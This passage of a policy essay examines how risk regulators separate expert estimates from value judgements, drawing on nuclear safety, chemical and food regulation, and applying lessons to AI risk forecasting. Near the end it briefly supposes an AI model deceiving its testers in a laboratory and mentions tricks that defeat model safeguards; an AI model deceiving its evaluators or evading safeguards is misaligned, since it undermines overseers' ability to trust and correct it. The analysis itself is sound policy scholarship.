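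Betz is right that some claims are hedged enough to be safe from error, but they may be too weak to help. "AI might cause a catastrophe" is a very safe claim, yet a government that would act on a 5% chance and ignore a 0.1% chance learns almost nothing from it. Betz takes seriously the objection that very cautious advice could lead to worse decisions, though he notes that those who raise it offer little detailed evidence. Somebody has to decide how much precision to give up for certainty, and that decision depends partly on what the advice is for.

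Ranges work well when they fall entirely on one side of the threshold for acting. If experts can defend only a range of 8% to 30%, an official with a 5% threshold can act without asking them to narrow it. If the range is 2% to 30%, the official needs a rule for deciding under that uncertainty, and choosing the rule is a value judgement. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends combining honest bounds with an explicit decision rule. He notes that conclusions based on weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while those that need strong assumptions often cause sharp disputes, and that many researchers still prefer exact predictions even when those predictions have fragile foundations.

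The form in which experts have to answer can also raise Rudner's problem. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that Rudner's argument survives if it covers how advisers must communicate their results as well as whether they accept hypotheses. An adviser often has to convert her beliefs into standard categories that do not fit them exactly. Climate assessments, for example, use "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. An expert whose honest range is 60% to 75% must decide whether to use the word, and would naturally consider which mistake would be worse.

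Vague categories cause more trouble because they also hide disagreement. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes US intelligence analysts who agreed to call an event in 1951 "a serious possibility". When one of them later asked the others what odds they had meant, the answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1 (20% to 80%).

An organiser can avoid most of this by asking for numbers and publishing them unrounded. Experts who give full probability distributions don't have to decide when a hypothesis is probable enough to assert or which verbal category to round to. They still depend on earlier researchers' choices about what to measure and how to classify it. They may also be unable to keep their fears out of their numbers. Whether they can is a psychological question, which arguments about the ideal scientist can't settle. Inductive risk is therefore a good reason to change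 the form of the question, but only weakly supports giving up on eliciting factual estimates separately from value judgements.

### Words that describe and evaluate

A probability distribution does not help if the experts disagree about what counts as the outcome. Betz acknowledges that his defence does not address this second problem, which he calls the "semantic critique". It concerns thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, such as Dupré's example of "violent".

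The philosopher Hilary Putnam's best-known example of a word that combines fact and value was "cruel". He thought nobody could split the word into a neutral description and a separate judgement, because knowing which acts count as cruel requires understanding what is wrong with them. Winsberg quotes him complaining that people often misheard him as saying that facts and values are the same.

"Disempowerment" works in a similar way. Two forecasters might agree that there is a 60% chance that by 2045 AI systems will draft most laws and set most budgets, while voters can still replace the officials who approve them but rarely do. One forecaster calls this human disempowerment because people no longer really govern themselves, and the other calls it sensible delegation. If both think other routes to disempowerment are negligible, the first will put the probability of disempowerment at about 60%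 and the second near zero, even though they expect the same future. "Harm" and "flourishing" raise the same difficulty, and AI questionnaires often use such words without defining them.

A definition can make the two forecasts comparable. For example, an organiser could ask for the probability that AI systems draft more than half of the laws passed by a particular parliament. But as with any definition of "violent", someone chose that measure because it seemed to capture part of what is bad about losing control, and a different measure might capture it better.

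A word can also go on implying praise or criticism after a technical definition has removed the reason for it. Economists call a distribution of goods "Pareto optimal" if nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Dupré imagines one man who owns everything in the world and enjoys knowing it. Giving a crust of bread to a starving child would spoil the man's pleasure, so the distribution is Pareto optimal. The definition is precise, but a reader who takes "optimal" to mean "good" will be badly misled.

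The philosopher Anna Alexandrova has proposed a way to keep using value-laden concepts. She studies the science of well-being, which contains many of what she calls mixed claims, empirical claims about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable depends on a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an example, because a researcher can test it only after deciding what it means for a life to go well. Replacing well-being with a neutral measure such as a hormone level would make the claim easier to test, but it would no longer be a claim about well-being.

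Alexandrova instead asks researchers to state the value premise openly and check whether it is controversial. If it is, they should debate it with the people it affects as well as with experts. For a question about AI and flourishing, the organiser might publish a definition based on life satisfaction and invite objections. Someone might reply that people could be very satisfied in a world where AI systems flatter them and make all their decisions. The organiser could then add a measure of how much control people have over their lives, and ask for separate forecasts of satisfaction and control.

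This makes a claim testable, but not neutral. It is less clear what researchers should do when the debate ends without agreement. The safest course is probably to report results under each of the main definitions. If the forecasts are similar, the dispute does not matter for that question, but if they are very different, policymakers need to know that before they read the headline number.

### What to remove, declare or hand over

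Organisers can remove the value judgements that come from forcing experts to answer in a particular form. They can replace "Is this a serious risk?" with a request for a probability, publish the number without converting it to a word, and ask experts for their best estimate without a safety margin. The decision can be just as cautious without that margin, because the decision-maker can still choose a low threshold for acting.

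Choices about definitions, data and models are harder to remove, because any study has to make some. An organiser can declare them and, where possible, show how the answer changes under the alternatives. The South African modellers did this for one factual assumption, that home-brewed alcohol would replace 30% of the reduction in recorded drinking, by testing values from 0% to 100%. Regulators sometimes deal with recurring choices by writing a risk assessment policy, which fixes the rules before anyone knows which side they will favour.

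Someone other than the forecaster should weigh the harm of a false alarm against that of a miss, and choose between contested definitions. But experts still have to identify what could go wrong. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, a few physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was infinitesimal. Douglas uses the case to show that hardly anyone outside Los Alamos could have thought of the danger, let alone ruled it out.

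Winsberg doubts that experts can neatly leave the value judgements to others. He argues that people combine beliefs and values without knowing exactly how, and that even a simple modelling choice depends on more preferences than anyone could write down. He would rather have scientists and the public make the important choices together, but he worries that the scientists, who would have to explain the options, might bring their own values into the explanation.

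His argument counts more against the hope of a perfect transfer than against the practice of asking. He accepts that someone who knows an adviser's values are close to her own has more reason to trust the advice. An official can also say, without listing all his preferences, that he would accept a 1% chance of a particular harm but not a 5% chance. Joint work is more promising for choices hidden in a model, especially if the public can see how the results change when the modellers choose differently.

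## Nuclear safety: expert probabilities and official limits

Nuclear regulation has one of the longest records of separating forecasts from judgements about acceptable risk. Since the 1970s, engineers have estimated how often reactors will fail dangerously, and public authorities have decided what failure rate is acceptable. Severe accidents are too rare for their frequency to be measured reliably, so the estimates rely heavily on expert judgement.

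### Multiplying through a chain of failures

In 1975 a US government team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen published the first full estimate of the risk from reactor accidents. The team did not ask anyone how likely a meltdown was. It broke accidents into steps that engineers could study separately. An event tree begins with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. The frequency of one path through the tree is

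frequency = f × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where f is how often the first fault happens and each q is the probability that the next safeguard fails, given all the failures before it.

Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 1,000, and the containment building then fails one time in ten. The core melts by this path once in a million years, and radioactive material escapes once in ten million. The analyst calculates the frequency of every other path in the same way, then adds up the frequencies of paths that end in the same kind of accident.

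The condition "given all the failures before it" matters because failures can share a cause. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. But if one in ten of the first pump's failures has a cause that also disables the second, both fail about one time in 1,000. In the year of Rasmussen's study, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to electrical cables, and the fire disabled many of the emergency systems.

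Rasmussen's team put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi), which is about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. The comparison is rough because the team studied only two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. Still, one tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns by flooding the backup power. Analysts can easily overlook shared causes like this, and overlooking any path to a meltdown lowers the estimate.

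### Eliciting the missing numbers

Engineers can test pumps thousands of times, but they can't repeatedly melt a reactor core to see whether the containment holds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore asked panels of experts to estimate the probabilities of such events. Its *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150, covered five American plants. Critics had objected to the way an earlier draft used expert opinion. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) describes the principles adopted afterward: choose experts with diverse opinions, train them in giving probabilities and avoiding common biases, and document everything.

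The panels first heard what was known about each issue. The experts then did their own analyses and met again to discuss them. Specialists in elicitation then interviewed each expert separately to obtain a probability distribution. The project averaged the distributions with equal weight, so the experts did not have to agree. It did not ask the panels whether the plants were safe enough.

The results had wide ranges. For the Surry plant in Virginia, the NRC's mean estimate of how often faults inside the plant would cause core damage was about 1 in 25,000 per year, with a 90% range from about 1 in 150,000 to about 1 in 8,000. The NRC estimated the frequency of core damage from external causes, such as earthquakes, for only two of the five plants. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* calls the formal elicitation process one of the project's major contributions.

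Averaging works less well when experts defend their own theories. In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern US reached very different results. In 1997, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) concluded that much of the difference came from how the studies had collected and combined expert opinion. It proposed assigning people separate roles. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) gives the current version of the procedure.

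A proponent argues for a particular model. A resource expert presents data without arguing for an interpretation. An evaluator has to consider all the credible data and models, including those of rivals, and judge how well the evidence supports each one. In the more elaborate versions of the procedure, the evaluators hold one workshop on the data and a second where proponents present their models and challenge each other's. The evaluators then build a preliminary model, learn at a third workshop which of their judgements affect the result most, and revise it. A review panel observes throughout and can object if the evaluators have ignored a defensible view.

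Suppose one model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a certain level of shaking, and a rival model gives 1 in 100,000. Each model's proponent might give it all the weight. An evaluator might give the first model 70% and the second 30%, for a mean of 7.3 in 100,000, and would have to explain the 70% in writing. If he invented the first model, he must defend its weight as he would for someone else's model. These weights are factual judgements about which model is right, unlike the weights stakeholders give to criteria.

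The procedure aims to capture the full range of interpretations that informed specialists could defend, so an evaluator who adds a safety margin breaks the rules as much as one who promotes his own theory. It is harder to establish whether people can set aside a theory they have spent years on. The earthquakes that would test the estimates may be centuries apart, so the procedure relies mainly on documentation and review. The NRC reports that many seismic studies used the guidelines in the 15 years after the committee published them.

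### Choosing the limits

None of these methods produces a limit. In the US, the NRC's commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, chose one in a 1986 policy statement on safety goals, which has two numerical objectives. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

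When the commission adopted the goals, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. Taking 0.1% of each gives

- prompt death: 0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million per year
- fatal cancer: 0.001 × 2/1,000 = 2 in a million per year

If 100,000 people live near a plant, the cancer goal would allow one extra death every five years. The estimates for all five plants in NUREG-1150 were below both limits. The goals were never a regulation, but they influenced many of the NRC's decisions, including when it could require an existing plant to make improvements.

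The 0.1% was a value judgement. Many people in the industry thought that 1% would be more appropriate, and no reactor study could have shown that they were wrong. The commission's reason was that a plant should not add significantly to its neighbours' risks, and it thought that at 0.1% the neighbours would have no special concern about living near one. Whether they would be concerned is a factual question, which the commission could have tested by asking them. Because the limit is a percentage of other risks, it would also tighten if roads became much safer, even if nobody had changed their mind about nuclear power.

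British officials explained more of their reasoning. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk and said that public opinion should underlie them. The Health and Safety Executive responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. It distinguishes a tolerable risk, which people live with for some benefit while expecting somebody to keep reducing it, from an acceptable one, which they are content to leave roughly as it is.

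| Annual risk of death | How the regulator used it | A risk of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | Work in high-risk groups in industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for the public | Traffic accidents |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations | Accidents at work in the safest industries |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Gas fires and explosions at home |

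Between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, an operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", taking the cost of further reductions into account. This requirement makes the British and American numbers hard to compare. The British upper limit for the public is 50 times the American cancer goal, but it is a maximum for a risk that the operator must still reduce where reasonably practicable, while the American goal is for the average risk to people nearby.

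The comparisons show what risks people already run, which is weaker evidence about what they should have to accept. A driver gets something in return for the risk of a crash, but the neighbour of a power station may get little more than anyone else on the grid. The Health and Safety Executive recognised this, noting that people want much lower levels for risks that others impose on them, and that two hazards with the same chance of death may not mean the same to everyone. It also wrote that final judgements about tolerability belong to the people who bear the risks, not to experts alone. In practice, a working group of mostly officials proposed the numbers, and the public could comment on and challenge them at a later inquiry. This process was more open than stating a limit only in a technical report, but it did not ask people what they would tolerate.

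### Two decisions about nuclear waste

In 1986 the US government had to choose three sites for detailed study as possible underground stores for nuclear waste. The five candidates were three sites in salt, one in volcanic tuff at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and one in basalt at Hanford in Washington state. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987) point out in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites* that studying a single site might cost $1 billion.

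The analysis followed the method used in Denver, on a much larger scale. Panels of technical specialists estimated each site's consequences, including deaths among workers and the public, environmental damage, cost, and leaks of radioactive material over the next 100,000 years. Department of Energy managers supplied the value trade-offs, such as how much money to spend to avoid a death. The Department of Energy (1986) then varied the estimates and the trade-offs separately, and tested every possible weighting of harm before the store closed against harm afterwards.

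Yucca Mountain ranked first, followed by the salt sites at Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Davis Canyon in Utah. Hanford ranked last. The department recommended Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford.

It had warned that the best three sites might not make the best set. Suppose each of the top three has a 30% chance of proving unsuitable, and the two salt sites share any flaw, so they fail together. The chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Replacing one of the salt sites with a site in a different rock lowers that chance to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 4.5%, even though the new site has a 50% chance of failing, provided it fails independently of the others.

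That argument is sound, but the Department of Energy made it in a separate report, without the explicit numbers it had given for everything else. Some members of Congress suspected that the department had chosen Hanford first and found reasons later. The department had always said that the Secretary of Energy would make the decision and that the method would only inform it. But a formal analysis gives little protection against that suspicion if the consideration that overturns its ranking is left out of the analysis.

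*Analysis of MUA Decision Methodology* found that construction cost drove the pre-closure ranking in the federal siting analysis, so that ranking mostly compared budgets rather than safety. The value trade-offs came from managers at the agency that wanted to build the store, not from people who would live near it. In a later exercise, described in *Multiattribute utility analysis as a framework for public participation*, stakeholders themselves used the method to choose a site for a hazardous-waste facility. The paper credits much of the exercise's success to separating technical judgements from value judgements. The federal siting analysis was never fully tested, because in 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain.

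Britain gave the value judgements to a body that didn't run the waste programme. In 2003 the government set up the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) to recommend what to do with the country's long-lived waste. Specialists scored a shortlist of storage and disposal options on criteria such as public safety, security and the burden on future generations. The committee's members weighted the criteria after hearing from citizens' panels, stakeholder groups and others. Deep disposal scored better than long-term storage under nearly all the weights they tried. The committee also compared the options as wholes, without calculating weighted scores, and in 2006 recommended deep disposal, with safe storage until a site was ready.

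The members therefore did not have to agree on the weights, but the separation caused conflict over the science. One member resigned in 2005 and the government dismissed another, and both complained that the committee was neglecting scientific expertise. A committee that keeps specialists out of the value judgements must still decide how much control they should have over which technical questions it asks and whom it asks.

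### Questions that science could not settle

Both waste decisions assumed that specialists could answer the factual questions. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that some questions are factual in form but science cannot answer them. He called these questions "trans-scientific".

His main example was the effect of very small doses of radiation. Researchers would need about eight billion mice to find out with 95% confidence whether a dose of about 0.15 rem (a unit of radiation dose) raises their mutation rate by half a percent. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Measuring it directly might mean building 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years.

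The same problem arises with people. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. Standard estimates imply that one rem of radiation raises that to roughly 20.05%. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level would need about ten million people who had received the dose and ten million who had not. For a dose of ten rem, about 100,000 in each group would be enough. Regulators therefore have reasonable evidence about large doses and have to extrapolate to small ones.

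The usual extrapolation is the linear no-threshold model, in which the added cancer risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero. Other possibilities are that doses below some threshold do no harm, or even that small doses are beneficial. When the NRC last overhauled its radiation rules in 1991, it acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. It adopted the linear model "as a policy matter" because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold. This risk assessment policy reflected a view that it is better to take unnecessary precautions than to let people get preventable cancers.

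Even people who use the same model can choose different limits. Around that time, the International Commission on Radiological Protection cut its recommended limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2, but the NRC kept its limit at 5.

### The dispute over low doses since 2025

If every dose carries some risk, a fixed limit doesn't settle how far below it a plant should keep doses. The NRC has required doses to be "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Judging what is reasonable requires putting a price on avoided radiation. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a cost threshold. (One person-rem is one person receiving one rem.) If a rem adds 0.05 percentage points to someone's chance of fatal cancer, this threshold equals about $10 million per death avoided. Shielding that costs $100,000 and spares ten workers one rem each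 would cost $10,000 per person-rem, so it would exceed the threshold.

Somebody might reject the shielding on factual grounds, because she thinks such doses are harmless, or on value grounds, because she accepts the linear model but wouldn't spend $20 million to prevent a death.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called the linear model flawed and told the NRC to reconsider the model and ALARA. The order also set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, then dropped ALARA, as Fortune (2026) reported. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a revision of its radiation standards that the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes as potentially the most significant since 1991.

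The NRC's response separated the two questions better than the order had. It found no scientific consensus on a threshold and no alternative model ready for use in regulation. It cited a 2020 analysis concluding that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the annual limit for workers. It therefore proposed to keep the linear model and the main dose limits but replace ALARA with a "graded approach", which would set specific precautions at specific doses below the limits. The NRC argues that ALARA is too subjective, and that inspectors and companies have come to treat any available dose reduction as compulsory.

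So the dispute is now mostly about how much effort a small risk deserves. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* stresses that the NRC has confirmed the science behind the linear model, and treats that science as the basis for ALARA. Pappas (2026) notes in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. NRC chairman Ho Nieh replies in the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* that the proposal removes only "unnecessary ambiguity".

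Fixed dose levels would be clearer and would move the value judgement from each plant to the regulator. The accountability argument supports this move if the regulator admits to making a value judgement. The NRC partly obscures its own judgement by saying that the risk from very low doses is sometimes within a margin of error that includes zero, which doesn't make the risk zero. If the true risk is equally likely to be zero or twice the linear estimate, the expected number of deaths is the same as under the linear estimate.

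The NRC also suggests that ALARA may do more harm to society than the radiation does, by holding back nuclear power. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates the savings to the whole industry at about $9.5 million a year, though it says some benefits were impossible to quantify. That estimate is little support for the claim that ALARA holds back nuclear power. The public could comment until 31 August 2026, and according to AIP, speakers at an NRC meeting expected final rules in November.

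### What carries over to AI

Xing and Morrow (2024), in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, recommend expert judgement where data are sparse or inapplicable, uncertainty is high, or the system is too complex to model accurately. AI risk meets all three conditions, so the nuclear approach to treating experts should transfer fairly well. An organiser can train forecasters, interview them separately, publish the spread of their answers, and let someone else decide what risk is tolerable.

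The chain of failures is harder to transfer to AI. An analyst could divide an AI-assisted cyberattack into steps: a criminal tries to use a model, the model's safeguards fail, the attack gets past the target's defences, and the damage spreads. But the failure rates would be hard to estimate. A reactor keeps roughly the same design for decades, while developers replace AI models within months, so a rate may be out of date before anyone has measured it properly. The steps also depend heavily on one another, because a trick that defeats one safeguard may defeat several. And attackers, unlike earthquakes, look for weaknesses in the defences.

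Reactor engineers also agree on what they are modelling. Their estimates of the chance that a containment building will fail may differ by a factor of ten, but they all agree that the fuel has to overheat before it melts. AI experts disagree about whether some of the worst outcomes are possible and about what would lead to them. When an AI expert gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, the number covers a chain of events that she may never have written down, and another expert's 5% may cover a different chain.

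SSHAC looks more promising here because its designers expected rival models. AI experts known for a public position could act as proponents, and others could evaluate their arguments and explain the weight they gave each. The organiser would first have to decide whose views count as technically defensible. Seismologists can usually settle that by pointing to shared data, but in AI the choice of evaluators could largely determine the answer. A sensible precaution would be to run two panels with different members and publish both results.

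A government could apply the limit used for reactors to AI, so that no system may add more than 0.1% to anyone's annual risk of accidental death. The NRC could compare its goals with NUREG-1150's risk estimates for particular plants. Without comparable estimates for AI, neither regulators nor developers could show whether a system met the limit.

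## Chemicals and food safety: separate bodies and written rules for judgement

Chemical regulators face the low-dose problem far more often than nuclear regulators do. Traces of many substances get into food, and often the best evidence about a substance is that large doses made rats or mice ill. Someone has to infer from this what small doses will do to people. Since the 1980s, governments have tried to keep bias out of these inferences by writing rules for them in advance. Some have also assigned the inferences to scientists who do not make the final decision.

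### The Red Book

In the 1970s, US agencies' decisions about chemicals such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde caused bitter disputes. Critics attacked how the agencies estimated risks, and Congress asked for a study of whether a separate organisation should estimate them instead. The National Research Council published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book.

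The committee that wrote it divided risk assessment into four steps. For a pesticide that leaves traces on apples, they would answer these questions:

1. Hazard identification: does the pesticide cause a particular illness, such as liver cancer?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the chance of illness change with the dose?
3. Exposure assessment: how much of the pesticide do people take in?
4. Risk characterisation: how large is the resulting risk, and how uncertain is the estimate?

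These are all factual questions, but the evidence is rarely enough to settle them without assumptions. Suppose 20% of rats develop tumours on a daily dose of 100 mg per kilogram of body weight, and people who eat the apples get 0.1 mg per kilogram. If people respond as rats do and the risk is proportional to the dose, each person's risk is 1 in 5,000, or 10,000 cancers among 50 million people. But the rat experiment is also consistent with a threshold below which doses are harmless, in which case there may be no cancers at all.

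The committee found that choosing between these methods of inference can involve both scientific judgement and policy. It called these choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the broader social and economic choices in risk management. Nuclear regulators made a choice of the first kind when they adopted the linear no-threshold model for radiation. Risk management includes deciding whether a risk of 1 in 5,000 justifies banning the pesticide and making apples more expensive. The committee thought confusion between the two kinds of choice had caused some of the controversy.

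Its remedy was the inference guideline, an explicit statement of which method assessors would use when data were inadequate. All federal agencies would follow the same guidelines, so companies could predict how an agency would treat a chemical, and nobody would have to reargue thresholds for every new substance. Assessors could still depart from a guideline if they had unusual evidence about a particular chemical.

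The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency put this into practice for cancer. Assessors extrapolated from high doses to low ones with a standard model that had no threshold, unless there was adequate evidence that the chemical worked differently. This default puts the burden of proof on a manufacturer who believes there is a threshold. A threshold default would shift the burden to people worried about the chemical, who would have to show that small doses do harm. The choice of default matters most when neither side can prove its case, but scientific evidence is also least useful for making the choice then.

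The committee wanted a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and management, but it advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation. The National Academies summary of the Red Book gives its reasons. The basic problem was a shortage of data, which reorganisation would not fix. Assessors and managers also need to talk to each other, and a separate body would be slower to produce the reports that regulators needed. The committee compared the arrangements at four agencies and found that none was clearly better, although the agencies differed too much for a rigorous comparison.

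### Codex and the European system

International food regulators preferred more separation. The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets food standards under two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. Its *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* (2003) call for a "functional separation" of assessment and management to protect the integrity of the science, avoid confusion about who does what and reduce conflicts of interest. They also describe interaction between assessors and managers as essential. The Commission's version for national governments, *Working Principles for Risk Analysis for Food Safety for Application by Governments* (2007), asks for separation only "to the degree practicable".

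Codex also requires risk managers to write the risk assessment policy before the assessment starts, after consulting the assessors and other interested parties. The policy's rules depend partly on values, so they are written by people with the authority to make value judgements. Setting the rules early also stops managers from choosing a rule because it clears a product they want to keep on the market.

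The European Union's general food law, Regulation 178/2002, created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) after mad cow disease and other scares had damaged public trust in food regulation. EFSA gives scientific advice, and the European Commission and the member states decide what to do. On paper, this institutional separation is almost exactly what the Red Book committee had advised against. The case of bisphenol A shows how much a purely advisory body can settle.

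### How a mouse study became a limit

Manufacturers use bisphenol A to make hard plastics and food can linings, and small amounts of it get into food. In 2015 EFSA set a temporary tolerable daily intake, the amount a person could consume every day for life without expected harm, of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. EFSA's *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023) lowered this to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram, a 20,000-fold reduction.

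EFSA first had to decide which effects counted as adverse. In the study it relied on, researchers gave bisphenol A to female mice during pregnancy and nursing. Their offspring had a higher percentage of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, in their spleens. The young mice were not ill, but EFSA treated the change as adverse because other research links these cells to inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis and asthma. Whether more Th17 cells lead to disease is a factual question, but the decision to call the increase harmful before anyone has shown that they do is partly a value judgement, since it depends on how much one minds missing a real danger.

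Next, EFSA converted the mouse dose into an equivalent human dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram. It divided this by 2.5 for remaining differences between mice and people, by 10 for differences among people, and by 2 for other uncertainties. Dividing by the combined factor of 50 gives 0.16 nanograms per kilogram, or 0.2 after rounding.

Such factors go back to the early 1950s. According to the National Research Council, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, Fitzhugh and Lehman, proposed taking the dose that had no observed effect on animals and dividing it by 100. They cited data suggesting that the average person might be up to 10 times as sensitive as a laboratory animal, and that some people might be 10 times as sensitive as the average. They claimed only a "reasonable certainty of no harm", and nobody estimated the probability of harm at the reduced dose.

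A safety factor combines an estimate of how much people's sensitivity varies with a choice about how many people to protect. Suppose one person in 100 is more than 10 times as sensitive as the average, and one in 10,000 is more than 30 times as sensitive. Dividing the average person's safe dose by 10 leaves 1% of people unprotected, and dividing it by 30 leaves 0.01%. Experiments can measure how sensitivity varies, but they can't determine how many people it is acceptable to leave unprotected.

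Regulators must also decide whether everyone should have the same limit. EFSA's key evidence concerned exposure in the womb and during nursing, but its limit applies to the whole population. A regulator could instead set a stricter limit for pregnant women and infants than for other people. EU packaging law already made a similar distinction. As the Food Packaging Forum described the rules in April 2023, manufacturers could not use bisphenol A in food containers for infants, but could use it in other plastics and coatings if no more than 0.05 mg passed into each kilogram of food.

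### The dispute behind the number

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejected the new limit and proposed 200 nanograms per kilogram, 1,000 times EFSA's figure but a twentieth of the 2015 limit. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also disagreed with EFSA, in what Medical Xpress (2023) called a "rare public rift" between EU agencies.

Much of the German case is factual. BfR points out that the mice in the key study lived in polycarbonate cages, which can release bisphenol A, and ate feed that nobody had tested for it, so their real dose is unclear. It also objects to the study EFSA used to convert mouse doses into human ones. That study measured blood levels in only one or two animals at a time, and for one hour instead of 24. BfR thinks this alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low. If so, the choice of effect and the treatment of uncertainty account for the remaining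 factor of 10 to 100 in the thousandfold gap.

Better experiments could settle the questions about cages and blood levels, but they would help less with the disagreement over what counts as harm. EU law requires agencies that cannot resolve a scientific dispute to publish a joint document explaining it, and EMA (2023) is the one on bisphenol A. The medicines agency accepts that the mice had more Th17 cells, but before basing a limit on such a change, it wants direct evidence that the change is a step towards disease. EFSA is willing to infer the link from the whole body of research, even if no single study demonstrates it. The joint document attributes the deadlock to differences in methods, purposes and definitions of adversity.

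The agencies' different purposes help to explain their different standards. EFSA wants a dose that is safe for everyone to eat for a lifetime. EMA weighs the benefits of medicines against their risks, and bisphenol A can be present in medicine containers and intravenous feeding bags. A false alarm about a feeding bag could hurt a patient who depends on it, whereas a false alarm about a can lining mostly costs money. An agency whose false alarms do more harm has reason to demand more evidence, as the argument from inductive risk implies. Each standard may suit its agency's purpose, but if so, the choice between them is not purely scientific.

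Science Media Centre España quotes EFSA's finding that even average consumers in every age group exceeded EFSA's new limit for bisphenol A. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023) observes that such a limit would essentially ban the chemical from food packaging, and in December 2024 the Commission, after consulting the member states, banned it from most materials that touch food. The Commission and the states formally made that decision, but once they had accepted 0.2 nanograms as the safe intake, they had little left to decide. BfR's limit would probably have given them a real choice between a ban and a tighter cap on how much passes into food.

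A problem like the Th17 one also arises in AI evaluation. A model that deceives its testers in a laboratory has not yet hurt anyone, just as the mice with unusual immune cells were still healthy, so experts may disagree about whether to call its behaviour harmful. They might similarly disagree about what counts as "disempowerment".

### Bees: assessors hand back a value question

EFSA handled a similar question differently when it revised its rules for testing pesticides on bees. EU law forbids pesticides with "unacceptable effects on the environment". To apply that to honey bees, someone must decide how much a pesticide may shrink a colony.

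Experts answered that question themselves in 2013, when EFSA's guidance treated any loss of more than 7% of a colony as unacceptable, according to Food Safety Magazine. The member states never endorsed the guidance. According to the Council of the European Union's *Setting a protection goal for honey bees* (2021), they thought field studies could not reliably measure such a small loss. *European Countries “improve” bees’ protection against pesticides by allowing important mortalities*, by the campaign group PAN Europe, gives another reason, that ministers feared losing too many pesticides. Both may be true, and a single percentage could not show whether a state objected to the measurement or to the level of protection.

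When the Commission asked for a revision in 2019, EFSA first offered the member states four ways to define an acceptable effect instead of proposing another percentage, according to the timeline in its *Pesticides and bees*. Most states preferred to compare the loss with the natural variation in colony size, which EFSA then simulated at about 23%. The states then had to choose a number within that range.

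| Largest acceptable loss | Member states in favour, early 2021 |
|---|---|
| 23% | 4 |
| 10% to 12.8% | 11 |
| 7% | 4 |
| No position | 4 |

The Commission proposed 10%, and in June 2021 a majority of agriculture ministers supported it. All the states could see the same simulations, so their different answers mostly show how much they valued bees relative to other things, such as farmers' access to pesticides, though their views of what field studies could measure also mattered. The Commission chose 10% partly because a loss of that size was difficult but possible to detect.

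That is a reasonable consideration, since nobody can enforce a limit without a way to tell whether a pesticide meets it. But neither that nor the comparison with natural variation makes a 10% loss harmless, because losses from a pesticide can add to natural ones. If weather and disease cut a colony of 10,000 bees by 23% and a pesticide then kills 10% of the survivors, 6,930 bees are left, a total loss of about 31%.

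Assessors who hand a value question to managers still influence the answer, because they produce the range from which the managers choose. Campaigners and members of the European Parliament objected that industry had paid for 10% of the development of EFSA's simulation model, and they preferred a rival model that would not be ready before mid-2023. The states did agree, though, that EFSA's simulations showed less variation than beekeepers would see in nature, which made them a cautious basis for a limit.

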